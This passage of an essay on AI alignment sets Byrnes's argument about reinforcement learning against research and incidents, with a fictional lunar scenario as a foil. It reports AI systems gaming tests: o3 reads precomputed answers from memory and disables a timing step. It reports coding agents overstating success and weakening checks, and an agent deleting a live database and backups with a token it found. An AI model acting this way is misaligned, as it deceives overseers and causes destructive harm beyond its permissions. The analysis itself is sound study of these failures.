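In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) cites Barnett's post as a polite version of the view he opposes. Byrnes agrees that language models have mostly behaved decently, and his argument starts from the reason they have done so.

Byrnes asks where a system's competence comes from. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and its prediction is also its output, so it imitates people without needing a desire to. He illustrates this with guessed figures for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random settings might produce the proof once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts. After learning from text it might succeed once in a thousand, after training on human preferences once in a hundred, and after training on problems with checkable answers three times in ten. On those figures, learning from text accounts for 47 of the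 roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement, and later training mostly selects among habits the model learned from the text.

A model that picks up those habits also picks up human motives. If it plans earthworks the way human engineers do, it will tend to move people off the site first, even if nobody tells it to.

Reinforcement learning works differently. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. It can also observe people, but Byrnes argues that observation teaches it facts without giving it motives. Someone who sees Ahmed standing in a queue may learn that the queue leads to ice cream, but has a reason to join only if they already want ice cream. By this argument, a program that watched engineers evacuate a site would learn that engineers do this without acquiring a motive to do the same.

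The program's motives would have to come from its score. Programmers write the reward function, the code that awards the score, and the program learns from that code as written, whatever the programmers intended. In a well-known early example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Byrnes expects a far more capable learner to find similar gaps in rules about the real world.

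Byrnes considers the obvious fix, which is to have a second model, trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, assign the score. Barnett imagined a similar use for GPT-4. Byrnes thinks this works in language models only because developers keep the result close to the text-trained original. A program that searches hard enough for a high score finds cases that the second model scores wrongly. In present models these tend to be harmless nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over, but a more powerful learner might find plans that succeed. The second model also cannot distinguish avoiding harm from avoiding being caught.

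Most of this concerns what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, which nobody has invented yet and which would not learn by imitation. Tests on language models cannot settle whether he is right about it. He also expects the protection that language models get from human habits to weaken as reinforcement learning shapes more of their behaviour, and that claim is easier to check.

TITAN seems to be the kind of machine Byrnes fears, since nothing in the retellings suggests that HESPER learned by imitating people. Barnett could therefore accept the lunar scene as a fair picture of such a network and still deny that the network resembles GPT-4.

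### Models that cheat on tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing the intended task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where models could do this. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The instructions explain that a program will check only loosely that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, noticed that the article was missing, read the checking code and made up a summary.

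Every leading model the researchers tested exploited its instructions in most of the settings. To find out whether reinforcement learning was responsible, they compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first this kind of training. The second model cheated more in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The rate of cheating rose by an average of 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere, and the developers had trained all of these models partly on coding and mathematics.

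Byrnes's argument predicts this pattern, although some of the rise may only reflect the models' greater skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models often got stuck in the harder settings before they could cheat. Rogero's review for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), describes an experiment that partly avoids this problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research told OpenAI's o3 model to assume that the user wanted one thing and the grading program rewarded another. o3 increasingly favoured the grader as its training progressed.

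Such failures can also arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero recounts how a program trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The effect of reinforcement learning can also vary. Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat in training became more deceptive in general, but that telling it during training that cheating was allowed reduced this wider effect. Byrnes also allows that better training methods might do less damage to good behaviour.

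METR's report is the best evidence on whether a model can tell that its conduct is unwanted. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. The evaluators then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

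METR next tried asking for better behaviour, using another programming task and twenty runs for each wording. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs. The figure was still 80 per cent when it was asked not to cheat, 95 per cent when it was asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and 70 per cent when it was told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. The gap between 80 and 95 per cent is only three runs, so the instructions probably did not make matters worse, but they clearly did not help much. In the settings Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, however, explicit prohibitions cut the cheating substantially, though they did not end it.

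These results support the reply to Barnett. On the graphics task, o3 could judge the plan correctly when asked, but it had carried out the plan anyway. How often o3 cheats depends heavily on the task. METR caught it cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of software tasks, and in every run of one research task where it could read the scoring code. People who took the same tests for money almost never cheated in these ways.

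o3's cheating only partly resembles the lunar bombardment. METR set both the goal and the score, and o3's permission to write and run code hardly extended to interfering with the clock. TITAN cleared the hill, exactly as the lunar crew had asked, but its method nearly killed them. o3 never produced a fast program, so a user would not have received what he asked for. Studies of cheating therefore provide more evidence about objectives that differ from people's wishes than about harm to bystanders.

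Later models still cheat. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its main software tests in the same set-up. In July, OpenAI models broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. It is still unclear whether greater ability makes cheating more common, since more capable models cheated less on one of the benchmarks Rogero reviews.

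### Leaving the limits unstated

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested requests closer to the operator's careless one. It used seven versions of each of 48 ordinary computing and office tasks, one complete and six with something vague or missing. Five language models attempted the tasks as agents, which can use software tools and carry out many steps unaided. Each model was tested with four different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and there were 20,160 runs in all.

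When Huang and colleagues stated every limit, the agents completed 77.0 per cent of runs and kept within the limits in 98.7 per cent. When the limits were left out, compliance fell to 4.7 per cent, and no run both finished the job and respected the missing limits. Completion barely changed, at 77.5 per cent, so an employer who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed the violations.

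The agents also seldom asked for information or permission. Across all the incomplete versions, they did so in roughly one run in ten with three of the harnesses and in about one in four with the fourth. TITAN, by contrast, did ask for constraints. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance only from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent.

The 4.7 per cent looks worse than it is, because it mostly shows that agents use whatever tools they find when they are not told otherwise. One task was to schedule a meeting without opening certain protected profiles. To build the incomplete version, which left that limit unstated, Huang and colleagues removed the warning from the request, trimmed the descriptions of the forbidden tools and left those tools available under plausible names. A new employee might well have opened the same files. By contrast,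 people know without a warning that ore should not fall on anyone, and a model that had learned from human writing would have far more information from which to infer that limit.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested agents on limits they could discover for themselves. The 205 scenarios take place on a simulated phone. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space, but expect to keep current projects and any file without a backup. The best of sixteen models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in scenarios that risked serious and irreversible harm, at 50 per cent.

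These scores are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter threw out every scenario that all the leading models passed. The way the agents failed is more informative. In many of the partial failures, the agent could have found the information it needed but acted without looking for it. A model may correctly predict that people would hate to lose the only copy of a file, yet delete one because it never checked for a backup.

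That complicates Barnett's optimism but doesn't affect his main point. The knowledge of what people value was probably there, since most of these requirements are obvious once pointed out. On the Moon, the same failure would be a network that contained the fact that falling rock kills people and had access to the crew's position, but fired without checking it. This failure falls between the explanations that blame TITAN's objective and those that blame its knowledge. Adding more facts would not fix it unless something also led the planner to look them up.

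### Two deleted databases

Tests can provoke misconduct that would not occur in ordinary work, so records of real use are valuable. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce of transcripts of people using coding agents. Transluce found that the agents often overstated their success and often weakened the checks on their work. In nearly two per cent of the transcripts, the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences.

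The best-documented accident happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, said a coding agent deleted its live customer database and the backups on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the agent had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into an obstacle.

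Nobody had told PocketOS's agent to delete anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Like the lunar crew, PocketOS had assigned a routine task, and the system used a drastic method that nobody had thought to rule out.

It is harder to establish whether the agent understood what its user wanted. Abdelwahab says that agents often distinguish poorly between a staging system and a live one. In the explanation Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and had not checked. If so, it was closer to the agents that failed to look for backups than to o3, which could identify its plan as unwanted. However, a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, because the text may only imitate the apologies that people write.

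It is doubtful that the agent had permission to delete the database. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, reports that it used an access token, a kind of password for programs, which it had found in an unrelated file. TITAN did not need to find a token because it already controlled the launcher. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes one of the agent's written rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Taken literally, that rule did not cover commands to a cloud provider, although any programmer would see that its purpose applied to them too. Similarly, a rule against harming people would not have protected the lunar relay.

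Unlike the bombardment, the deletion does not seem to have solved the original problem. The harm was also smaller and easier to undo. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage, and Railway later recovered the data.

A lesser accident resembles the version of the lunar story in which the crew only asked a question. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo described asking the company's own agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up a new one and wiped the disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups. This is one customer's account, and it doesn't explain why the agent acted. If the account is right, the user had asked only for a diagnosis and had not given the agent permission to repair or erase anything.

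After the PocketOS case, Tom's Hardware reports, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to commands from programs. People who deleted data through Railway's website could already reverse the decision during that time, but a program's command took effect immediately. A delay before the mass driver fired would also have helped the survey team, provided that someone told them where it was aimed.
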